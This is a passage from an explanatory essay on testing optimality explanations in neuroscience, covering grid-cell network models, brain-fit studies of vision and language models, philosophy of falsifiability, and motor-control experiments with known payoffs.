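Each grid cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is at any of many places on the floor, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex and belong to a handful of modules. Within a module, all the cells have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. The lattice spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

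Neuroscientists have good evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) cites an experiment on mice in which removing a receptor disrupted the grid cells but spared other cells that respond to places, and the mice became worse at path integration. It is less clear why the brain would use a triangular lattice for this.

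In 2018, Andrea Banino and his colleagues reported that grid-like units emerged in a network trained to navigate. Ben Sorscher and his colleagues objected in 2019 that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. But they also found clear triangular lattices when they trained networks on path integration with units that, like real neurons, could not have negative activity. Such results suggested that grid cells simply follow from the task.

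Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Each network received a starting position in a square arena 2.2 meters wide, followed by a series of velocities, and had to report where it was. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for triangular symmetry. Most networks learned the task, but few formed grids, even though the search focused on settings close to ones that had produced grids before.

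The readout, the format in which the network had to output its position, mattered most. Grids did not form in networks that output coordinates, or in networks that output position through a set of simulated place cells, each with a single bump of activity centered on its own spot. Grids appeared almost only when each bump had a wider bump subtracted from it, leaving a surrounding trough that real place cells do not have.

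A short calculation shows why the trough matters. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. In a single smooth bump, the longest waves are the strongest. Now subtract a second bump that is s times as wide but has the same total activity. If σ is the width of the first bump, waves of length L have a strength proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−s²σ²k²/2), where k = 2π/L

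This is zero for infinitely long waves and almost zero for very short ones, so it peaks in between. If s is 2, the strongest waves are about 6.5σ long. A network that must reproduce such targets efficiently will favor waves near that length, and when activity can't be negative, the best combination is a triangular lattice. The programmer sets the grid's spacing by choosing σ. In the networks that Schaeffer and his colleagues trained, the spacing increased with σ, and almost every network formed only one module.

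Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several earlier papers described a different readout from the one in the code. The papers described subtracting bumps of equal height, which cancel at the center and leave a ring-shaped trough with no peak. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the described readout, no grids appeared.

Training compares a network's output with the readout, so the readout is part of the objective function. Networks with different readouts all learned to track their position, but they minimized different losses. The objective that produced grids was closer to reproducing the activity of cells with a particular kind of trough than to tracking position.

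Sorscher and his colleagues replied that grids appear when their earlier theory predicts them and are absent when it predicts none. A theory that predicts which readouts will work is better than trial and error. Schaeffer and his colleagues had confirmed half of this one, since no lattices formed outside the range of readouts it allowed. Inside that range, however, most networks scored no better than smoothed noise. In a dense search of the range, one run out of 1,086 outscored the networks with the usual readout, but two more runs with the same settings and different random starting points did not.

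Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is fatal, because the brain could have the right settings. They consider it more serious that nobody has observed place cells with the required trough. Both sides agree that more realistic place cells fail to produce grids in this framework.

### What later grid models ruled out

Grid-like units can also appear without path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports them in a memoryless network that navigated by vision alone. Other theorists have derived triangular lattices by requiring only an efficient code for position. So the presence of a lattice is not enough to show that path integration is the objective.

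Dorrell and Whittington find that support in the alignment of cells within a module. Efficient coding alone produces lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, whereas all the lattices in a real module have the same orientation. This alignment is a disadvantage if the cells only encode position, because if one cell responds the same way in two places, so does every other cell in the module. But it helps with path integration, because the cell that was active and the direction of the animal's step are enough to determine which cell in the module should fire next, wherever the animal is.

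They also calculated the best code when there are fewer neurons than places to distinguish. That code depends on whether the animal must path-integrate and whether the loss is "linear". Roughly, a linear loss keeps rewarding the code for further separating places that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear one stops doing so.

| | Linear loss | Nonlinear loss |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells with one field each | Place cells with several scattered fields |
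| Path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the bottom right combination matches the brain. With plenty of neurons, place cells with one field each are optimal in all four cases. The table shows much more than a single successful network could, because it includes the objectives and constraints under which grid cells would not be optimal.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the field has largely settled on path integration with an accurate and biologically plausible code. They built some of the models they favor, and they chose the nonlinear loss partly because linear losses fail to produce several modules. But they also report that these models, when extended to three dimensions, almost always predict a regular, densely packed lattice. In animals that move through three-dimensional space, grid cells instead seem to fire at irregularly scattered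 places.

Many trained networks also use a different mechanism from the brain's. Several research groups found that standard networks path-integrate using units that fire in parallel bands, and that they can do so without their grid cells. The brain seems to use cells that respond to both position and direction of movement, and the connections researchers have measured between these cells and ordinary grid cells fit this mechanism. Sharing a task therefore did not lead the networks to the brain's solution, though Cao and Yamins could answer that tracking position in a small empty arena is too easy a task to force both into the same one.

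### Different objectives, similar fits in vision

A study can have either of two faults without the other: adjusting the setup until grid cells appear, or accepting a fit that rival objectives would match. Path integration may be the right objective for grid cells even though the early networks depended on a convenient readout. Nobody tuned the best object-recognition networks to resemble a monkey's brain. As Cao and Yamins point out, engineers who knew hardly anything about neuroscience built them to win image-recognition contests. But networks trained on another objective might have fitted the brain just as well.

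Some researchers had taken the success of category-trained networks in matching human brain responses as support for the idea that categories shape the visual system. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (2022), Talia Konkle and George Alvarez tested a rival objective. They trained networks without category labels to give similar responses to different views of the same photograph and different responses to other photographs. These networks matched human brain responses about as well as category-trained networks did. This result removed much of the support for the idea that categories shape the visual system, though it didn't show that the idea was wrong.

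In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons of how well 224 vision models predicted human brain responses to images, measured with high-resolution functional MRI. According to the preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, models with markedly different objectives predicted these responses almost equally well when other factors were held constant. For example, models that learned from images alone and models that learned to match images with language performed almost equally well. Models with very different architectures also did about equally well.

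Some researchers had suggested that the human visual cortex is aligned with language, because models trained with language predict its responses well. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, found that language models also accurately predict the visual responses of non-human primates. Since these animals have no human language, the fit can't be evidence that learning a language shaped the responses.

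In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) offer an explanation for these ties. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of variation in network activity, from networks that differed in task, architecture and training data. The dimensions that best matched the human brain were the ones that most networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If a network resembles the brain mainly through what it has in common with networks trained on other tasks, we can't infer from the resemblance which of those tasks the brain performs.

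Despite these results, some objectives produce networks that match the brain better than others. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training data and objective often mattered more than architecture for the match with brains and behavior. In *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization*, networks trained to answer correctly despite small image changes designed to mislead them matched V1 and the neighboring area V2 significantly better than networks with ordinary training on the same kind of task. Comparisons with brain data can therefore show that one objective fits worse than another, even if many others fit about equally well.

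### Next-word prediction and the language areas

The largest dispute of this kind concerns language. Many language models learn by predicting the next word, and supporters of predictive coding think brains learn in a similar way. Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with recordings from people who were reading or listening to language. For each model, they fitted weighted sums of its units to part of the brain data, predicted the rest, and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured responses. They divided this correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach given the noise in the data.

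The best model, GPT2-XL, scored close to 100 percent on two of the three datasets and 32 percent on the third. These scores are percentages of a ceiling, and the ceilings were correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even a perfect score on the first dataset would mean the model accounted for about a tenth of the variance in the measured responses.

Schrimpf and his colleagues found that, across models, the brain score had a correlation of 0.44 with accuracy at predicting the next word. No other language task they tested showed a significant relationship. They concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found a stronger relationship in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022). They varied the models' architecture and amount of training, and obtained correlations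 of 0.57 when brain activity was measured with functional MRI and 0.77 when it was measured from the brain's magnetic field.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, reproduced the correlation between how well a representation predicts the next word and how well it fits the brain, but showed that this is weak evidence for predictive coding. They scanned five people listening to podcasts and compared the scans with 97 representations, mostly taken from different layers of a smaller number of language-processing models. Next-word prediction had a correlation of 0.847 with fit to the brain. A representation's general usefulness, measured by how well it could be used to reconstruct the other 96, had a correlation of 0.864, which was not significantly different.

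Antonello and Huth then tried a deliberately absurd objective, translating English into German. The better a representation could reconstruct the internal features of a translation program, the better it tended to fit the brain, with a correlation of 0.780. By the reasoning used for next-word prediction, the listeners' brains would be optimized for translation into German, a language that none of them spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth argue instead that some representations capture many aspects of language, which makes them good at next-word prediction, translation and fitting the brain. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) also reports that the general features of language models, rather than their idiosyncratic ones, predict brain responses.

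Antonello and Huth looked for a result that would favor prediction specifically. In GPT-2, next-word prediction improves almost steadily from the first layer to the last, but the fit to the brain peaks between 60 and 80 percent of the way through and then drops sharply. In the 12-layer version, the last layer explained nothing in the brain data that the ninth didn't. This counts against the idea that the language areas hold predictions in the same form as the model's final layer. Learning to predict could still have shaped those areas, since training on prediction also produced GPT-2's middle layers. Antonello and Huth anticipate this defense and consider it too vague unless its supporters say what it rules out. They don't regard their results as evidence against predictive coding.

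*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi et al., 2026) called the original correlation itself into question by reanalyzing the same three datasets. Idan Blank co-wrote both this paper and the original study. The original study had randomly assigned sentences to the fitting and testing sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity at neighboring moments is similar for reasons unrelated to the words, and a model can exploit this. Hadidi and his colleagues built a model that contained no information about language and only treated sentences close together in time as similar. It predicted the brain data as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets.

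When they held out whole passages or stories for testing, this model's score necessarily fell to zero, and GPT2-XL stayed above it. But the relationship with next-word prediction largely disappeared. Across 36 of the original models, it was significant only because of two that give each word the same representation whatever the context, and it was not significant among the other 34. A word's position, the rate at which words occurred and, for one dataset, the meanings of individual words together accounted for more than 80 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98 percent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained, which undermines the earlier suggestion that its architecture is brain-like even before training.

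The lack of a correlation among 34 models doesn't prove there is no relationship. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often do find one. But better data won't remove the objection from German translation, since Antonello and Huth tested their models on whole stories not used in the fitting and still found that several objectives fitted about equally well.

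Other researchers have looked for predictions in the brain more directly. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) found that adding information about upcoming words to a language model improved its fit to the brain activity of 304 people listening to short stories. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues that offers another explanation. Words in ordinary language depend on one another. "Better late than" is usually followed by "never", so a brain that merely represented those three words would seem to contain information about "never" before the speaker said it. A brain that does predict the next word would base its prediction on the same earlier words, so this kind of experiment can't easily distinguish a prediction from a record of what the listener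 has just heard.

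## What makes an objective explanation testable

The critic's third premise is that a principle that fits any behavior doesn't explain any. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, seems to be a counterexample. By itself it fits every path an object might take, because a physicist can always work out what force would produce that path. But like the principle of stationary action, it helps explain motion once something else is added, such as the law of gravity, which gives the force on each planet.

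The premise is therefore plausible for a complete explanation but false for its individual parts. The claim that a system optimizes something explains nothing by itself, but it can be part of an explanation whose other parts rule out a great deal.

### Popper, Lakatos and two missing planets

Popper came to his criterion partly by comparing Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper objected that Adler's theory would have fitted any other man too. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have measured a different angle during the eclipse of 1919.

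Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory with a new auxiliary assumption if it made the theory more testable. Imre Lakatos thought that simple versions of Popper's view still condemned too much good science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), those versions make many scientists look irrational for keeping hypotheses they should have recognized as refuted.

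Lakatos therefore assessed whole research programs. Godfrey-Smith's lecture slides, *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), summarize Lakatos's account. A program has a hard core of essential ideas and a protective belt of less fundamental ones. Scientists use the belt to apply the core to particular phenomena, and they can test the two only in combination. When a prediction fails, they should change the belt, not the core, and the change should be progressive, meaning that it extends the program to new phenomena or makes it more precise. Lakatos also wanted the changed theory to make new predictions, some of which come true. A program is degenerating if its changes only accommodate facts that are already known.

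Two episodes in astronomy show the difference. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because he specified where astronomers should look for each planet.

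By the same standard, Parker and his colleagues made progress when they allowed for the size of male dung flies, because this gave them a new prediction that proved correct. Their suggestion that males can't recognize virgins will count as progress only if someone tests it and finds it true.

Testability depends largely on whether the objective itself belongs to the core or to the belt. If the core is "insect eyes maximize sharpness", repeated failures of its predictions in good light will eventually discredit it. But if the core is only "insect eyes are optimal for something", theorists can replace sharpness with another objective after each failure, so no measurement can test the core.

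### Can fruitfulness replace falsifiability?

Defenders of optimality in biology and psychology often reply that data can refute each model, while the framework that produces the models should be judged by how fruitful it is. Neuroscientists debated this reply in The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?* Cian O'Donnell argued that a theory is useful if it helps people think of the next good experiment, even if no one can falsify it. The philosopher David Barack did not mind an untestable theory as long as it was joined to something that made testable predictions. Grace Lindsay, who moderated, asked how anyone could tell in advance which of two untestable theories would inspire better experiments.

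Her question is hard to answer, because researchers usually learn whether a framework is fruitful only after years of using it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised a similar difficulty for Lakatos. A degenerating program may recover, so scientists can never determine from Lakatos's standard when to give it up.

Even a good record is limited evidence for a framework. A framework can lead to excellent experiments even if its core is false. For example, biologists who look for good design in an organ may discover how it works and find that it is far from optimal. The record also has to include failures. If theorists try 20 wrong objectives on a neuron, and each has a 5 percent chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one will fit is 64 percent. If they publish only the fits, the framework will look fruitful even if all its objectives are wrong.

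The defense is therefore sound within its limits, but it makes testability depend on the individual models. They have to be capable of failing, and theorists have to report it when they do.

### What puts an objective at risk

According to Bialek, anyone who proposes that a living system maximizes some quantity should define that quantity mathematically, explain what prevents it from being arbitrarily large, and ideally measure it and compare it with the highest possible value. The proposal should also yield predictions for independent experiments. He sees replacing fitted parameters with such principles as a serious effort "precisely because it has the possibility of failure."

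Evidence for the objective and the prior should come from somewhere other than the behavior they explain. In early work on how flies see motion, Bialek and Marc Potters had to guess how often a fly encounters each combination of movement and changing light. Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and his colleagues later built a camera that imitates a patch of the fly's eye and records its own rotation, and they carried it through the woods to measure this. For most of what the camera recorded, the best estimate of speed was roughly the change in brightness over time multiplied by the change in brightness across space. Researchers in the 1950s had inferred a rule of this kind from the behavior of beetles. The rule looks like a mistake because its estimate quadruples when the contrast of the scene doubles, but the camera's recordings, which nobody chose to fit insect behavior, show that it is sensible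 for an animal in the woods.

The theorist also has to state the constraints and limit the number of free parameters. In *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, Młynarski (2025) writes the quantity to be maximized as

U = (performance of the task) − λ × (cost)

where λ determines how heavily the cost counts. Like the adjustable weight in the lens formula, λ weakens the test if the theorist sets it separately for each neuron. Młynarski also gives three reasons why neighboring cells in the retina may differ even though all of them are efficient. They may have different objectives, they may receive different inputs, or they may divide one task among themselves. Each reason is plausible, but a theorist who may choose among them cell by cell can account for almost any difference.

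Applying one rule to many cells is riskier. According to a 1982 theory of the retina, a ganglion cell, which sends signals from the eye to the brain, should compare the light at the center of its field with the light in a surrounding area. When its input is noisy, the surround should be broader, because averaging over a larger area reduces the noise. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues recorded from thousands of these cells and found broad, shallow surrounds in cells covering the dim lower part of the visual field and sharper ones in cells covering the bright upper part. Surrounds that were the same everywhere or varied in the opposite direction would have counted against the theory.

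Finally, an explanation based on an objective needs to be compared with specific alternatives. In the discussion in The Transmitter, Stephanie Palmer described finding that cells in the retina carry close to the maximum possible information about a stimulus's future. She then fitted a standard textbook model of the same cells, which has no predictive objective, and found that it fell short of that maximum. If the textbook model had reached it too, the cells' performance would have been no reason to think that prediction was their objective.

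### Changing the environment

Many sensory neurons adapt to recent stimuli. Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, worked out how this adaptation could reveal a neuron's objective. They considered a code that represents one quantity, such as speed, with a limited range of activity. Greater sensitivity to some speeds leaves less of that range for others, and the objective determines the best way to divide it.

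Suppose that a neuron responds to slow and fast movements, that each group covers an equally wide band of speeds, and that both are equally common. Whether the neuron maximizes information or minimizes squared error, it should devote half its range to each. The experimenter now makes slow movements eight times as common as fast ones. The two objectives then have different consequences:

| Objective | Range for slow movements | Range for fast movements | Use of the range |
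|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize information | 8/9 | 1/9 | Even, as before |
| Minimize squared error | 2/3 | 1/3 | Slow part used four times as heavily as an equal length of the fast part |

When certain movements come to make up eight-ninths of a neuron's stimuli, a neuron that maximizes information devotes eight-ninths of its response range to them, so it still uses every part of that range equally often. Rast and Drugowitsch show that, of the objectives they consider, only the one that approximates information keeps the pattern of activity the same however the stimuli change.

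They apply this result to H1, the blowfly's motion-sensitive neuron. When experimenters made the fly's visual motion vary more widely, H1's response curve stretched to match, and its pattern of activity stayed the same. Rast and Drugowitsch regard this as evidence that H1 maximizes information. But if one set of speeds is only a stretched copy of another, the best curve for squared error, or for any other fixed power of the error, stretches by the same factor. The observation therefore fits Park and Pillow's high exponent for H1 equally well. To distinguish the objectives, an experimenter would have to change the shape of the speed distribution, as in the example of slow and fast movements.

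A neuron may avoid high activity to save energy, so its responses may reflect this constraint as well as its objective. Rast and Drugowitsch propose an experiment to separate the two. The experimenter presents all speeds equally often, lets the neuron adapt, and measures how often it uses each part of its range. The experimenter uses these frequencies to set how often each speed appears in the next round, and repeats the process until the frequencies stop changing. The neuron is then equally sensitive to every speed, and in this special case the best code depends on the constraint but not on the objective. Once the experimenter knows the constraint, they can infer the objective from the first round.

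So far this is a proposal, supported by mathematics and a small simulation. It assumes that the neuron adapts fully, that its noise stays the same, and that only one feature of the stimulus matters. The experimenter would also need another set of stimuli to test the result, because the earlier rounds were used to fit the constraint and the objective.

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to whole networks. They infer a reward from a network's activity, then use it to predict how the activity will change if the inputs change or some cells die. In one simulation, they arranged 12 neurons in a ring and optimized their connections for a reward given whenever exactly four adjacent neurons were active. A "coding cost" limited how closely each neuron could follow its inputs. They then tried to recover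 the reward from the activity under three assumptions about its form. One assumption, that the reward depended only on how many neurons were active, was wrong because the reward also depended on whether those neurons were adjacent.

In the states that the network visited, all three inferred rewards matched the true one reasonably well. When Chalk and his colleagues raised the coding cost and optimized the network again, two of the inferred rewards predicted the new activity, but the one based only on the number of active neurons did not. Nobody knows the true reward for a real brain, so such predictions are the main way to detect that an inferred reward is wrong.

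In this method, investigators choose the objective only after seeing the behavior. This is not a problem if they then hold the objective fixed and test it on behavior they did not use to choose it. But the test works only if the network adapts to the new conditions. If a real network failed to match the prediction, a defender of the objective could argue that the network had not finished adapting, as with the bacteria on glycerol. Chalk and colleagues also warn that their method may mislead if the network was only approximately optimal to begin with.

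### Asking the data how optimal a system is

Few biological systems are exactly optimal, so researchers need a way to test whether a system is closer to the optimum than chance would make it. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, turn the hypothesis of optimality into a prior. They begin with a utility U(θ), which scores each possible setting θ of the system, and give each setting the probability

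P(θ) = exp(βU(θ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is zero, all settings are equally probable. As β rises, good settings become more probable than bad ones, and if β is extremely large, only the best setting has any real chance. The question for the data is whether they favor a β above zero.

Suppose that neurons of some type have four possible settings, and that an experimenter determines the settings of 15 neurons:

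| Setting | Utility | Probability if β = 0 | Probability if β = 0.69 | Neurons observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 7% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 25% | 13% | 2 |
| C | 2 | 25% | 27% | 4 |
| D | 3 | 25% | 53% | 8 |

The observations are most probable when β is 0.69, about 42 times as probable as when β is zero. To judge whether that ratio is large, the experimenter simulates many groups of 15 neurons with random settings and counts how often they produce a ratio at least as high. Here they would do so less than 1 percent of the time. If the numbers of neurons had been in the reverse order, no positive β would have made the observations more probable than a β of zero, and the hypothesis would have failed.

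Młynarski and colleagues also measure how strongly a system is optimized. Their scale runs from 0, the average utility of random settings, to 1, the highest possible utility. In the example, random settings average 1.5, the best setting scores 3, and the neurons average 2.27, which puts them at 0.51. Researchers can rarely determine a neuron's setting exactly from real recordings, so the method averages over all the settings that could have produced the data.

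They applied the method to 250 neurons from the primary visual cortex of macaques. Under the proposed objective, sparse coding, a neuron should respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. They compared each neuron's receptive field, the pattern of light it responds to, with a million random patterns. A neuron passed if its receptive field scored higher than 95 percent of them. About 12 of the 250 would have passed by chance, but 204 did. As a population, the neurons reached 0.69 on the scale. The estimated β also closely predicted how widely the scores varied between neurons.

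Random patterns are a weak alternative, however, because other objectives may also favor orderly receptive fields over random ones. The result therefore doesn't show that sparse coding is the right objective. The neurons also fell into three groups. The largest, with 135 neurons, reached 0.94, another 95 neurons reached 0.52, and the remaining 20 were close to zero. Młynarski and his colleagues suggest that the lower groups may face unknown constraints or have a different objective. This is a familiar way to defend an objective against a poor fit, though they present the analysis as a demonstration of their method, not a conclusion about visual cortex.

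The results from the rat's retina are more informative because they cover two objectives. The 117 cells reached 0.85 for predictive coding, which here means responding to the difference between the present light and the light expected from past light. The estimated β was negative for the other objective, transmitting as much information as possible about the present light, which means that the cells' settings tended to lie away from those this objective favors.

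The answer also depends on which settings the investigator considers possible. Suppose someone adds four settings with zero utility to the four in the table. The 15 neurons haven't changed, but the ratio in favor of optimization rises from 42 to more than 100,000, because neurons with random settings would now do much worse. An investigator can therefore make almost any working system look highly optimized by comparing it with enough systems that don't work. Młynarski and his colleagues acknowledge that the range of settings affects the result, and they warn that optimality becomes easier to claim as the utility becomes more flexible.

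### Several objectives at once

When a system has to serve several objectives, the weights on them become free parameters. For example, a neuron's arbor, the branching fibers that connect its cell body to its synapses, uses less material if its total wiring is short, but carries signals faster if its routes are separate and direct. Suppose one arbor has 10 units of wire and a delay of 8 units, and another has 14 units of wire and a delay of 5. The first is better if the weight on wire is more than three-quarters of the weight on delay, and the second is better if it is less. A theorist who is free to choose the weights can therefore call either arbor optimal.

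*Neural Optimization*, by Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021), recommends testing whether a design is Pareto optimal, which doesn't require knowing the weights of the objectives. A design is Pareto optimal if no possible alternative is better for one objective without being worse for another. Both of these arbors may pass, but an arbor with 15 units of wire and a delay of 7 fails, because the one with 14 units and a delay of 5 is better on both.

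Researchers can therefore compare real arbors with the best that a computer can generate. Pallasdies and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Arjun Chandrasekhar and Saket Navlakha did this for many brain regions and species. The real arbors lay close to the Pareto boundary, the line formed by the best compromises, and different types of neurons lay at different places along it. The arbors of cells with urgent tasks are presumably optimized more for speed. To test that, researchers would have to determine how urgent a cell's task is without looking at its arbor.

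A test for Pareto optimality becomes easier to pass as theorists add objectives. Suppose 100 designs have random, unrelated scores on each objective. On average, about 5 of them are Pareto optimal with two objectives, and about 44 with five. Pallasdies and colleagues note that a system may lie off the Pareto boundary either because it isn't optimal or because the analysis left out an objective. Proposing a missing objective is legitimate, but because adding it makes the test easier to pass, it needs evidence of its own.

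Another version of the method infers objectives from the data instead of naming them first. Under certain assumptions, the traits of animals that trade off two objectives should plot along a straight line, and the traits of animals that trade off three should fill a triangle. Measurements of how the worm *C. elegans* moves form a triangle with roaming, dwelling and resting at its corners. Researchers have interpreted these as exploring, exploiting food, and saving energy. The interpretations are reasonable, but researchers made them after finding the triangle. Traits can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to trade-offs, such as shared ancestry, so the standard statistical test finds lines and triangles too often.

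### When many settings are almost equally good

Animals of the same species often differ greatly in the strengths of their neural connections and in the numbers of channels in their cell membranes. This looks like evidence that nothing has tuned these quantities to an optimum. Bialek argues that it need not be, because performance may hardly depend on some of them. Suppose that an animal's performance is

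F = 100 − (a − 5)² − 0.0001(b − 5)²

The best setting is a = 5 and b = 5. Changing a by 1 lowers the score by one point, but b has to change by 100 to lower it as much. Animals with widely different values of b can therefore all be within a point of the optimum.

Bialek and his collaborators found this pattern in several systems, including a simulated network of 100 neurons. The network has 10,000 connection strengths, but only about 100 combinations of them appreciably affect its performance, and the sizes of those effects differ by a factor of roughly 100,000. Two such networks could have very different connections and do their task almost equally well.

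A theory of this network's objective would therefore predict about 100 combinations of connections and leave the other 9,900 almost unconstrained. Measuring a single connection would reveal little about whether the objective was right. Młynarski and colleagues' test would also lose its power if random settings did almost as well as the best, because no real system could then score much better than random.

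However, such a theory can predict the variation itself. Bialek describes variable populations with the same exponential formula that Młynarski and colleagues use as a prior. In the example, the formula implies that animals should vary 100 times as widely in b as in a. If they varied equally in both, that would count against the objective, the formula or both. To make this prediction, the theorist has to calculate how performance depends on each quantity before measuring the animals. Not every system can vary so widely without losing performance, and Bialek reports that the pattern disappeared in an artificial network trained to give images randomly chosen labels. If the theorist merely assumes that performance is insensitive to whatever varies, variation can never count against the objective.

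## Experiments that fixed the objective first

When nobody knows what an animal is trying to achieve, an experimenter can instead pay people to pursue a specific goal. In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a small green circle on a screen within 700 milliseconds. Each hit earned 100 points, which were worth money. A red circle overlapped the green one, and people who touched it lost 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the block of trials. Pointing that fast is imprecise, so a person who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes touch the red one.

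The experimenters measured each person's scatter and calculated the aim point that would earn the most. The calculation is simpler for strips than for circles. Suppose that a green strip of width w has a red strip along its left edge. Let s be the standard deviation of the person's touches, G the reward for touching green and L the loss for touching red. Aiming slightly further right keeps some touches from straying over the left edge, where each would forgo G and cost L. But it pushes others over the right edge, where each forgoes G. The two effects balance when the aim point lies to the right of the middle by

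shift = (s²/w) × ln(1 + L/G)

With a strip 18 mm wide, a reward of 100 and a loss of 500, someone with a scatter of 4 mm should shift their aim by 1.6 mm, and someone with a scatter of 6 mm by 3.6 mm. The theory has no free parameters, because the experimenters set the payoffs and measure the scatter. It would fail if people kept aiming at the middle, or if steady and unsteady people shifted equally far.

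Trommershäuser and her colleagues found that people moved their aim away from the red circle roughly as predicted and earned close to the maximum. The aim points are better evidence than the earnings. In the example with strips, the steadier person would earn about 94 points per touch at the best aim point and 91 at the middle, so high earnings would hardly show that she had taken the penalty into account. The unsteady person would earn about 71 at her best aim point and 53 at the middle.

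### When payment does not set the objective

Paying people for a result doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017), people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor showed the hand's position, but with a sideways shift that varied from reach to reach. Small shifts were common, and large ones, always to the same side, were rare. A person who wants as many hits as possible should correct for the most common shift, while one who wants to minimize squared error should correct for the average shift.

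One group saw where the cursor ended up and also received two Canadian cents, a pleasant sound and an expanding target for each hit. These people behaved like people who had received no rewards, although the experimenters had expected them to rely more on the rewards when the view of the cursor was poor. With no view of the cursor, the groups' average correction was within about 1 mm of the one that minimizes squared error, and the rewarded group repeatedly missed the target. In a second experiment, people who received the rewards but could not see their errors maximized their hits.

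Cashaback and colleagues expected people to maximize their payment, but this hypothesis failed. After seeing the first result, they concluded that the brain gives errors much more weight than rewards when it has information about both. The second experiment could have contradicted this conclusion, but people who received both kinds of feedback again minimized roughly squared error.

In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, changing the feedback changed the objective. The first group in this timing study received feedback based on a lopsided measure of error, and their responses fitted a cost function of the same shape. They might have been following an error signal of their own that happened to be similar, so the experimenters gave a new group feedback based on a standard measure. The standard cost function best explained the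 responses of four of the six people in this group, and the lopsided one explained none of them best.

### The cost of missing by a centimeter

Outside the laboratory nobody pays us for reaching accurately, so researchers have to measure how much people mind their errors. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert did this in 2004 with a virtual pea shooter whose shots scattered lopsidedly around the place where the person aimed. Suppose, to simplify their design, that 80 percent of shots land 1 cm to the left of the aim point and 20 percent land 4 cm to the right. The average displacement is zero. If a miss of size e costs eᵖ, a person who shifts the aim to the right by a centimeters has an average cost of

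0.8 × (1 − a)ᵖ + 0.2 × (4 + a)ᵖ

When p is 2, this is lowest with no shift. When p is 1.7, the best shift is 0.39 cm, and when p is 1.5, it is 0.71 cm. The lower p is, the less the person minds rare large misses and the further they shift their aim to reduce the common small ones. The experimenter can therefore work out p from the shift.

Any single shift in this range corresponds to some exponent, so a test requires measuring how the shift changes with the scatter. If 90 percent of shots now land 1 cm to the left and 10 percent land 9 cm to the right, a person with an exponent of 1.7 should shift by 0.58 cm. Körding and Wolpert varied the lopsidedness of the scatter and found that people minded large misses less than squared error implies. An exponent of about 1.7 described people's behavior well, but so did an "inverted Gaussian", a penalty that rises with small errors and then levels off.

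Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, tested whether either cost function carried over to a different task. Using electrodes that picked up their muscle signals, 24 participants tensed their forearms to make a cursor follow a wave across a screen. This form of control is imprecise, and even without added scatter, people were typically off by about a centimeter, compared with a quarter of a millimeter in the earlier task.

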